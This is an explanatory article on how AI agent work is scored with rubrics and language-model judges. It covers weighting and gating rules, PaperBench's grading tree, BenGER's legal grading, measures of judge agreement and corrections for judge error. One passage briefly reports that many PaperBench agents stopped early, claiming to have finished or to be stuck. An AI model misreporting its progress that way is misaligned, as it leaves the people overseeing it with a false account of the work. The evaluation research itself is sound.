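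Evaluators can use a rubric and pairwise comparison on the same task. If three refactorings meet every must-have criterion, they may get equal rubric scores even though one is easier to read. A judge could then compare just those three in pairs, which takes three comparisons, or six if each pair is judged in both orders. This keeps unacceptable changes out of the comparison, and evaluators don't have to define in advance every way one good refactoring could be better than another.

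## How verdicts become scores, and what several categories add

A judge that checks 20 criteria returns 20 verdicts, but a developer wants to know whether to accept the solution, and a benchmark has to report a number. A program usually combines the verdicts. Changing the rule it uses can turn a pass into a fail, or reverse the order of two solutions, even when the verdicts stay the same.

### Rules for combining verdicts

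The simplest rule is a weighted sum. The program adds the points for every criterion the solution meets, subtracts a penalty for every fault described by a negative criterion, and divides by the points available:

*S* = max(0, Σ *wᵢmᵢ* − Σ *pⱼfⱼ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the solution meets it and 0 if not. The penalty for fault *j* is *pⱼ*, and *fⱼ* is 1 if the solution has that fault. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the score from becoming negative.

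A rubric for the buffer task might give 4 points for creating the shared package, 3 for using it in the original file, 2 for deleting the old copy and 1 for a comment, and subtract 3 for altering unrelated code. An agent that does everything except delete the old copy scores 8 out of 10, or 80%. If it also alters unrelated code, it scores 5, or 50%.

The evaluator needs another rule to get a pass or fail. In the table, *Cₖ* is the score for category *k*, calculated like *S* but only from that category's criteria.

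| Rule | A solution passes if | What it can make up for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pass threshold | *S* ≥ *t* | Any fault, if it still has enough points |
| All must-haves | Π *mᵢ* × Π (1 − *fⱼ*) = 1, over the must-have criteria and disqualifying faults | Only faults outside the must-haves |
| Gate | *S* ≥ *t* and *Cₖ* ≥ *gₖ* | Any fault that leaves category *k* at or above its minimum, *gₖ* |

The agent that left the old copy behind passes with a threshold of 70%, as in LifeSciBench. If deleting the copy is a must-have, as it would be in SWE Atlas, the agent fails no matter how good the rest of its work is. If passing requires a minimum score in a "removal of leftovers" category, the agent could miss a small leftover and still pass, but it could not miss most of them.

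Weights can also make a criterion mandatory by accident. If the threshold is 70%, a solution that fails any criterion worth more than 30% of the points can't pass.

A cap is a less abrupt alternative to a gate. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, uses the Thai bar's 0-to-10 grading scale. An answer with the wrong conclusion can earn at most 4 points, even if its reasoning is good, and one with the right conclusion but unusable reasoning can earn at most 1. A weighted sum that split the points equally between conclusion and reasoning would give that second answer 5.

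### Two solutions and several winners

Two code changes, A and B, both pass all the tests. Experts' criteria cover four categories, including aspects of correctness that the tests miss, and the judge's verdicts give these scores:

| Category | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Strategy | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maintainability | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Documentation | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Solution A is well documented and slightly more correct than solution B, but its overall strategy is poor. With weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 for the four categories, A scores 36 + 9 + 16 + 10 = 71 and B scores 32 + 24 + 12 + 4 = 72. Moving 10 points of weight from strategy to correctness puts A ahead.

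| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 40/30/20/10 | 71 | 72 |
| Weights 50/20/20/10 | 77 | 72 |
| Equal weights | 75 | 65 |
| Either of the first two sets of weights, with a gate of 0.5 on strategy | Fails | Passes the gate |
| Either of the first two sets of weights, with a gate of 0.5 on documentation | Passes the gate | Fails |

If maintainability and documentation keep their weights of 20 and 10, B leads whenever strategy's weight is above about 28. Whether strategy deserves 25 or 30 depends on what the developer cares about, and can't be determined by measuring A or B. Someone who will discard the program next month may prefer A, while a team that will build on it for ten years may prefer B. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment, because it means valuing good documentation as much as correct code.

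Choosing a gate is also a value judgment, because a gate on strategy rejects A while the same gate on documentation rejects B. The evaluator should decide which weakness is unacceptable before seeing which solution the rule will reject.

### PaperBench averages its criteria up a tree

Choosing weights is harder when a task has hundreds of criteria, so *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, arranges the criteria in a tree. Each task gives an agent one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent must write its own code to reproduce the paper's results, without looking at the original code or the rubric. Evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

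The top item in each tree is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper. The rubric's writers, working with one of the paper's authors, split this into main parts and kept splitting until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these lowest-level items, called leaves. A judge marks each leaf as pass or fail. A program then works up to the top of the tree, scoring each item as the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

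Suppose a small tree has two branches, one for building the method (weight 3) and one for the main experiment (weight 2). The method branch has four equally weighted leaves and the agent passes three, so the branch scores 0.75. The experiment branch has one leaf for writing the code (weight 1), one for running it (weight 1) and one for matching the paper's result (weight 2). The agent passes the first two, so this branch scores 0.5. The final score is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 65%.

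An advantage of the tree is that splitting a requirement into more leaves doesn't increase its weight. One paper's rubric has 1,963 leaves and another's has 69, but the two papers count equally in the benchmark's average. The score is still a weighted sum, so an agent can make up for any failed leaf by passing others, as the agent in the example did when it earned 65% without reproducing the result.

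The leaves fall into three types. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts who had graded partial replications of five papers by hand. They measured the judge's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of truly satisfied leaves that it passes.

| Type of leaf | What the judge decides | Leaves | Judge's F1 |
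|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code seems to implement the requirement correctly | 3,674 | 0.72 |
| Execution | Whether a particular step ran | 4,076 | 0.82 |
| Result match | Whether the output supports a particular result from the paper | 566 | 0.94 |

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an overall F1 of 0.83, while random verdicts scored 0.49. Grading one submission cost about $66, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. The judge was best at comparing results and worst at deciding from the code alone whether an implementation was right.

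In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Many agents stopped early, claiming to have finished or to be stuck. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%. They also recruited eight people who had or were working toward machine learning doctorates. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

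### What PaperBench scores mean now

In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, reported PaperBench scores of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to a footnote, these scores come from Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code-development leaves and never runs the code.

Code-Dev scores aren't comparable with the original 21.0% or the human 41.4%. The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, though with a different agent setup and judge. Models have become much better at writing code that looks like a correct implementation, but the scores are weaker evidence that the code reproduces the results. In o1's runs, scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.48, and the original judge was least accurate on the leaves that Code-Dev keeps. The line that Starace and colleagues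 fitted to those runs predicts about 47% on the full benchmark for a Code-Dev score of 93%, but a line fitted to one old model is a weak basis for predicting new models' scores.

The difference between the two versions matters for safety because Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure models' autonomy under OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who mistook 93% for a score on the full version would conclude that models can already replicate most AI research on their own.

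Separate scores for each type of leaf would make this mistake less likely. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends the idea to other sciences, reports a score for each stage. It assigns every leaf to modelling, execution or validation, then divides the weight the agent earned in each stage by the total weight available there. A reader can see whether an agent set up a sensible scientific model but failed to run it, or ran everything and drew an unsupported conclusion.

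### BenGER turns ten scores into a grade

*BenGER*, the benchmark of German law, has far fewer items than PaperBench but has the judge grade each on a scale. The correctness of the result is worth 20 of the 100 points. Legal knowledge and the application of the law to the facts are worth 15 each. Finding the issues, choosing the right legal basis, treating the main problems in depth and following the proper method are worth 10 each. Organisation, terminology and formalities such as citations share the last 10 points.

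A program-friendly table then converts the total to the scale from 0 to 18 that German law examiners use. The steps are very uneven:

| Points out of 100 | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0 |
| 13–25 | 1 |
| 26–38 | 2 |
| 39–49 | 3 |
| 50–53 | 4, the lowest pass |
| 54–56 | 5 |
| 70–73 | 10 |
| 97–100 | 18 |

Improving an answer from 26 to 38 points doesn't change its grade, but improving it from 50 to 57 adds two grades. The conversion also affects averages. A system that scores 50 on two exams gets a 4 on both. A system that scores 30 and 70 also averages 50 points, but its grades are 2 and 10, which average 6. Neither average shows that the second system failed an exam.

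The exam rubric and the Thai scale both reward reasoning, but the Thai scale penalizes a wrong conclusion more heavily. Under the exam rubric, an answer that gets 0 out of 20 for its result can still pass with 50 of the other 80 points, whereas the Thai scale would give an answer with the wrong conclusion at most 4 out of 10. The German judge's instructions also rule out penalizing the same mistake twice. If an early error affects later steps, the judge should grade the later reasoning as if the early step had been right.

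BenGER's results also show how much the pass rate at a given threshold depends on the judge's strictness. When six models graded the same answers, the share of passes ranged from 58% to 88%. The other five judges still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, with correlations of at least 0.92. Many answers scored close to the 50-point threshold, so a slightly more generous judge could pass many more of them without changing which system looked best.

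### What profiles and pass rates hide

Separate scores for each category can show why a system loses points. Two kinds of weak answer were especially common in BenGER's exams. Some answers ran to more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the law and for depth, and these came mostly from the leading commercial models. Others were well structured but based on the wrong legal rules, and these came mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between these two problems. Better access to legal sources might help a model that relies on the wrong rules, but it would do little for one that writes long, shallow answers.

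Profiles can also distinguish systems with equal overall scores. *SA-Bench* (2026) uses four dimensions to measure how faithfully a model's code follows a research paper. On one paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.208 overall, but Claude scored higher on the first two dimensions (0.382 to 0.279 and 0.225 to 0.138) and DeepSeek scored higher on the other two (0.250 to 0.143 and 0.167 to 0.083). Results from a single paper can't show whether these differences would hold on others.

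Partial credit can reveal differences that a pass rate misses. In Qwen's published results, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max each passed 27.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agents' work, but their partial-credit scores were 45.1 and 52.4. If a pass counts as 100 points, Opus 4.8 averaged about 25 points on the tasks it failed and Qwen3.8-Max about 35.

This extra detail is most useful when many systems have similar pass rates. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) argues that one pass/fail result per task is too coarse to separate the leading agents, and recommends a scale with room for solutions better than the reference, plus a separate measure of cost. The effect it describes was clear on one benchmark, weak on a second and absent on a third. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes a similar case using a benchmark on reproducing scientific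 results, where agents with statistically indistinguishable accuracy still differed in efficiency and reliability.

But partial credit can hide whether any of the work is usable. Suppose one agent meets 70% of the criteria on every task, while another meets all of them on 70% of tasks and none on the rest. Both average 70%, but only the second ever delivers a finished solution.

On BenGER's set of 15 new exams, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.3 points and GPT-5.4 averaged 66.6, but GPT-5.4 passed all 15 while Opus failed one. With so few exams, the difference could be chance. Still, someone who mainly wants to avoid a failing answer would look at the pass rate first.

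In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) rescored stored results from three benchmarks to measure how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They kept the agents' work and the verdicts the same.

| Benchmark | Passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Passed at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal tasks | 0.17% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
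| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The legal tasks have about 60 checks each, so the strictest rule, which requires passing all of them, is very hard to satisfy. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 60 independent checks would pass them all only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). More checks also give the judge more chances to reject a correct solution by mistake. In 8.2% of attempts at the legal tasks, the agent passed at least 80% of the checks but not all of them. These near misses were almost 50 times as common as passes.

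The order of the agents hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.975 between the strict and partial-credit rankings. That is reassuring if the goal is only to find the best agent, although the legal comparison included just five agents. A stable ranking doesn't help in judging whether an agent can do the job, because 0.17% and 30% would lead to very different conclusions.

### Testing whether categories are distinct

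Four category scores are worth reporting separately only if they measure different things. A judge might give a solution more credit for strategy because its documentation is clear. Psychologists call this a halo effect and documented it in human raters long before language models existed. Separate calls for each criterion are partly meant to prevent this, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them for that reason.

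Good engineers tend to be good at several things, so a high correlation between categories doesn't prove that there is a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essays and uses a statistical model to estimate how much correlation remains between a rater's category scores after accounting for real differences in ability. By this measure, the language-model judges showed no more halo than people did. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When the analysis left out the language models, the estimates for the same human raters were between 0.00 and 0.26.

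To test whether two categories are distinct, an evaluator can start by correcting their correlation for noise. Random errors in the scores make two categories look less alike than they are. The standard correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of category 1 × reliability of category 2)

Suppose the scores for strategy and maintainability have a correlation of 0.72 across several hundred solutions. If each score has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.72 ÷ 0.8 = 0.9, so the categories overlap heavily but may still differ. If each has a reliability of only 0.72, the corrected correlation is 1, and the data give no reason to treat the categories as separate. The reliabilities must come from the same set of solutions, because they depend on how varied the solutions are as well as on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test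 Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge alone.

The formal test uses confirmatory factor analysis, which treats the criteria in each category as noisy signs of one underlying quality. The evaluator fits two models to the verdicts, one that estimates the correlations between these qualities and one that fixes them all at 1, which amounts to a single overall quality. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the model with separate qualities fits significantly better. At the usual 5% level, the cut-off is an improvement in the chi-square statistic of 3.84 for two categories and 12.59 for four, which have six correlations between them. These cut-offs are somewhat conservative because a correlation can't exceed 1.

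With thousands of solutions, even a corrected correlation of 0.98 can differ significantly from 1, so the evaluator should report the correlation as well as the test result. The mix of solutions also affects the correlation. If half come from a very weak model and half from a very strong one, scores in every category will rise and fall together. Comparing solutions to the same task from systems of similar ability is a fairer test.

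Even then, the test doesn't show whether a high correlation comes from the solutions or from the judge. Having different judges score different categories can help separate the two. If strategy and maintainability have a correlation of 0.8 when one judge scores both, but only 0.5 when two equally reliable judges score one each, much of the overlap probably comes from the judge's overall impression. Another check is to damage only a solution's documentation and see whether its strategy score falls.

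BenGER shows why a stable ranking can't replace these tests. Leaving out organisation, terminology and formalities didn't change the order of the 12 systems. But those dimensions carry only 10 of the 100 points, so they could hardly have changed the order even if they measured something completely different.

If two categories turn out not to be distinct, the evaluator can merge them in the published results, but the individual criteria may still be worth keeping. For example, a must-have criterion about deleting old code is useful to a developer even if agents that delete old code also tend to write good documentation.

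### Several scores but one decision

More scores also give developers more chances to choose a flattering one. Suppose two systems are equally good and chance alone decides which leads in each of four independent categories. A given system will lead in at least one category 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), and its developer can advertise that category. Developers have even more freedom if they can change the weights after seeing the results, as the example of A and B shows. Evaluators can limit this by publishing the categories, weights and gates in advance and then reporting every score.

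If one solution is at least as good as another in every category and better in one, it scores higher under any positive weights. A and B are each better than the other in some category, so a developer who can merge only one of them needs a rule for choosing. A published profile doesn't provide that rule, but a developer who disagrees with the published weights can use the profile to apply different ones without grading the work again.

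With a gate, that decision can depend heavily on the judge's accuracy in one category. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a case in which a gate passed more answers when it used the judge's scores than when it used the correct labels. If a judge were too generous about strategy, a gate on strategy would pass answers it was meant to stop, even if the judge's errors in other categories made the overall average look right.

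The best rule also depends on which mistake would be worse. A company deciding whether an agent can merge code without review should care most about must-haves, since nobody will fix what the agent missed. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability has more reason to look at partial credit. An agent that meets 80% of the criteria for a harmful task fails under a rule that requires every must-have, but a person with some expertise might be able to supply the rest.

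## How often judges agree with experts, and how to correct for their errors

Because a score depends on the judge's verdicts, evaluators check those verdicts by having experts grade some of the same work and measuring how often the judge and the experts agree. The simplest measure of agreement makes many judges look better than they are.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

Percentage agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. If most of the correct verdicts are the same, a judge can score well without reading anything. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) presents RuVerBench, a set of criteria that people have already checked. The agents met 698 of the 843 criteria in its coding part, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with the human labels 83% of the time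 while missing every unmet criterion.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on met criteria with its accuracy on unmet criteria. The judge that always answers "met" is right on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and removes the agreement that chance would produce:

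κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the two graders' verdicts were unrelated. Suppose an expert marks 80% of criteria as met and a judge marks 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them. If they agree on 87%, kappa is 0.13 ÷ 0.26 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

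The table applies all three measures to imaginary judges, using RuVerBench's mix of met and unmet coding criteria.

| Judge | Correct on met criteria | Correct on unmet criteria | Percentage agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 100% | 0% | 83% | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 97% | 40% | 87% | 68.5% | 0.45 |
| Even-handed | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.57 |

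The lenient judge has the highest percentage agreement, although it misses 60% of the faults.

Real judges show a similar gap between percentage agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference verdict on 84.9% of MT-Bench items, but its kappa was only 0.51. Across all the judges, kappa averaged 38.6 points below percentage agreement on MT-Bench and 10.4 points below on another benchmark, RewardBench. The two measures use different scales, so the gap isn't an error rate. Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts, which makes kappas from different benchmarks hard to compare. If half of the criteria in the table were met, the even-handed judge's kappa would rise from 0.57 to 0.70 with no change in its accuracy.

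When graders give numbers instead of yes/no verdicts, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random error. Suppose an expert gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 points, and a judge gives them 6, 8 and 10. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the scores rise together. The version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement is lower, because it also accounts for the judge scoring every answer 2 points higher. The answers contribute a variance of 4 and the difference between the graders contributes a variance of 2, so the ICC is 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.67. If the pass mark is 6, the judge passes the first answer, which the expert would fail.

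### Judges against 2,458 human labels

RuVerBench has 2,458 criteria. Of these, 1,615 apply to research reports written by AI systems, and 843 apply to full records of coding agents at work, including their messages, commands and mistakes. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the coding records about 49,400. A judge reads one report or record and decides whether it meets one criterion.

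Two groups of people labelled every criterion without seeing each other's labels. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the 18 judges, averaged over categories of criteria.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
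| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding records. The human average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the researchers' internal group, and GPT-5.4 scored between them. The comparison slightly favours people, because a mistake that both groups made became the official answer. These judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

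Judges scored highest on checking a report's format and lower on checking its logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. In coding, judges were weakest at checking the agent's tool use and its compliance with rules. These checks cover the whole record, since a single command can break a rule. A judge's overall score can hide this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on checking whether the agent did the requested task but only 72.1 on checking tool use.

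Peng and colleagues examined the leading judges' mistakes and found two common types. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence. One criterion required an agent to combine similar tests, and GPT-5.4 marked it as met because some tests were combined, although others were still repetitive. At other times a judge added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code, because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

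The results apply to clear yes/no criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, lacked the necessary evidence or combined several conditions. A judge that scores 94.7 on this set may do much worse at deciding whether a synthesis plan is wise.

### What prompts, batches and votes change

Peng and colleagues also tried different grading methods with six of the judges on a fifth of the criteria. In one test, they told the judges either to accept equivalent wording or to require explicit and complete evidence. On research reports, neither instruction changed any judge's score by more than 4 points. On coding records, the strict instruction raised the scores of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

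Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but the result for Kimi, the strongest of the six judges on coding, doesn't fit that conclusion well. The coding sample also had only about 170 criteria, most of them probably met, so changing the verdicts on a few unmet criteria could move a score by several points. Evaluators should test the exact prompt on human-labelled examples instead of assuming that a stricter one is better.

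Batching several criteria into one call had a much larger effect. Giving a judge two to four criteria at once made a modest difference on research reports, from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5. On coding records, Kimi K2.6 dropped by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 by 35.4 when given five criteria per call. In the RAND study by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4.1 usually did best with the whole rubric in one call, but most of those answers were far shorter. For long records, a separate call for each criterion seems worth the cost.

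Taking the majority of three to five votes by the same judge added about a point or less on research reports and up to 4.3 points on coding records. Further votes added almost nothing, and for GPT-OSS-120B, nine votes on coding records were 3.6 points worse than one.

Majority voting can make a judge less accurate because it reinforces whichever verdict the judge usually gives. If a judge has a 30% chance of being right on a criterion, a majority of three verdicts is right 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 21.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those criteria, its single verdicts were correct 10.5% of the time, and majorities of five were correct 4.4% of the time.

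### Reliable rankings from unreliable scores

A judge can be good enough to rank systems but still be unreliable on individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had 32 language models each complete 100 writing tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored every answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria. They did this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 gradings.

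| What the judges' scores have in common | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the 32 models, by average score | Spearman correlation | 0.99 |
| Which answers by the same model are better | Pearson correlation | 0.72 |
| The actual score of each answer | ICC | 0.67 |

Both results can be true because averaging many scores reduces random error. Suppose one model's answers deserve a 7 on average and another's a 6, and single scores vary randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. If the judge grades one answer from each model, the better model gets the higher score about 64% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the standard deviation of each average falls to 0.2, and the better model has the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

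The models in the study were also easy to tell apart. They ranged from base models not trained to follow instructions, one of which averaged 1.2 out of 10, to DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 7.8. The judges would probably agree less about the order of ten leading models. Their scores for DeepSeek-R1's answers had an ICC of only 0.38. Part of that drop may be statistical, because answers of similar quality leave less real variation for the judges to agree on.

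High agreement on rankings is common. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses exams for Brazilian magistrates, four judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. This supports using a judge to compare systems that differ clearly over many tasks. It is weak support for using the same judge on single answers, such as deciding whether to merge a code change, whether a solution passes, or whether to reward an answer in training. For those uses, the relevant figures are the 0.72 and the 0.67.

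Averaging scores doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time, and different judges can make the same error. In one task, a model wrote a pitch to investors for a private tutoring company in China. The judges scored it above 9 and praised its formatting and confident projections, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. Song and colleagues then told each judge to write down relevant knowledge and its own rubric before grading. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

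Across the answers of two models, this procedure lowered agreement between the judges by 21 to 34%. Song and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the judges had mostly agreed about surface polish, but part of it may simply reflect that judges with different rubrics were scoring different things. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.24 when they wrote their rubrics entirely independently, and about 0.62 when they were given the same five headings. No people graded the answers, so the study can't show which method was more accurate, but it does show that agreement between judges is poor evidence of accuracy.

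### How far experts agree with each other

A judge can't be expected to agree with an expert more closely than a second expert would. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) measured how closely law professors agreed. Sixteen law schools put the same one-hour question in their contracts exams, and each contributed five answers. The professors (17 by Nagl's count) then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale without a scoring guide.

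The ICC for one professor was 0.58, while the reliability of the average grade was 0.96. The higher figure follows from the lower one. An ICC of 0.58 means that 58% of the variation in one professor's grades reflected differences between the answers that the professors recognised in common, and 42% came from the professor's own strictness, taste and inconsistency. Averaging *k* independent graders keeps the common part and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*), which is the Spearman-Brown formula, usually written as:

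reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.58 and *k* = 17, this gives 9.86 ÷ 10.28 = 0.96. Three professors would reach 0.81, and it would take seven to reach 0.90. A single expert is therefore a much noisier standard for evaluating a judge than a panel is.

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and averaging can't remove a preference they all share. The professors' average grades correlated with answer length (0.56) and handwriting quality (0.25). Longer answers may have contained more law, but neat handwriting is a less plausible sign of legal skill.

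Comparisons between judges and people often use different standards for each. In BenGER, three reviewers of German legal answers had an ICC of 0.63 with each other, while the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. The judge had the easier comparison, because an average is less noisy than a single reviewer's scores. Under the same assumptions as above, a fourth reviewer would be expected to correlate at about 0.73 with that average, so the judge did about as well as another reviewer would.

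*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, compares a model judge with experts more directly. Experts looked at a model's work and a professional's work on the same task, without labels, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a judge on GPT-5 to make the same comparison. They scored agreement between two graders as 1 if both chose the same side, 0 if they chose opposite sides and 0.5 if only one declared a tie.

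By this measure, the judge agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Picking at random would give 50%, so the judge's margin over chance was about three quarters of the experts' (15.7 points versus 20.8). Patwardhan and colleagues left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably. The judge also agreed less with experts when it graded strong models from OpenAI, its own developer. The judge and the experts were choosing between two pieces of work, so the figures don't show how well a judge would apply a rubric.

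Low agreement between experts is normal in technical work too. The chemists' ratings of synthesis steps showed this, and maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Judges sometimes fall short of even this level of agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares a judge with a person whose ratings the researchers had set aside, on groups of items about which people agreed to a similar degree. On three benchmarks, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability, the best previously published judges scored below that person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those judges.

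This looks worse than the RuVerBench results, but readability is partly a matter of taste, while whether an agent ran a certain command has a definite answer. *TO-Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the design of mechanical parts. An AI judge agreed with four human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, partly because it avoided low scores. In 31 of 200 comparisons for one set of designs, a reviewer gave a 2 out of 5 and the judge gave a 3.

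### How small errors add up

A judge that is right 95% of the time on each criterion can still fail most solutions that meet every criterion. Suppose a rubric has 17 must-have criteria, a solution meets all of them, and the judge's errors are independent. The solution passes only if the judge gets every verdict right, which happens 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 42% of the time. For 90% of such solutions to pass, the judge would have to be right about 99.4% of the time on each criterion.

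The same judge rarely passes a solution that should fail. A solution that misses exactly one criterion passes only if the judge errs on that criterion and gets the other 16 right, and the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁶, or about 2%. A long list of required criteria therefore makes a judge very strict, even if it is equally likely to err in either direction on each one.

Real errors tend to cluster. If a judge misunderstands a solution, it may get several criteria wrong at once, so the same number of errors affects fewer perfect solutions. Some criteria are also so easy that a judge almost never gets them wrong. The best refactoring score in SWE Atlas, 48.6%, is above the 42% in this example, so its judge must make fewer errors than in the example, make them in clusters, or grade fewer than 17 must-haves on a typical task.

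Errors also distort pass rates when the judge gives only one verdict per solution. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable solutions that it passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable ones that it fails. If *t* is the true share of acceptable solutions, the observed pass rate is:

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

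*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity passes 60% of solutions, the true pass rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 56%. The judge wrongly passes about 6.6% of all solutions and wrongly fails about 2.8%, so the observed pass rate is nearly 4 points too high.

This correction applies to the whole group and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. If a developer merges every solution that passes, 11% of the merged solutions will be unacceptable.

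The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every system. Suppose a new model produces the same share of acceptable solutions, but its faults are harder to spot, and the judge's specificity falls from 85% to 70%. The observed pass rate rises from 60% to about 67%, even though the true rate is still 56%. An evaluator who kept using the old specificity would estimate the true rate at 65%. Each new system therefore needs some human grading of its own.

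### Grading a sample by hand

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from solutions that experts have graded. The sample needs to be fairly large, especially for the rarer verdict. If the 85% specificity comes from 100 unacceptable solutions, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. Because of that uncertainty alone, the true pass rate in the example could be anywhere from 52% to 60%.

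Many published checks are much smaller. For *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark on reading engineering diagrams, one expert graded 15 outputs. The correlation between the expert's scores and the judges' scores was 0.67. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40. With 15 outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.24 to 0.88, so the agreement could be anywhere from weak to very good.

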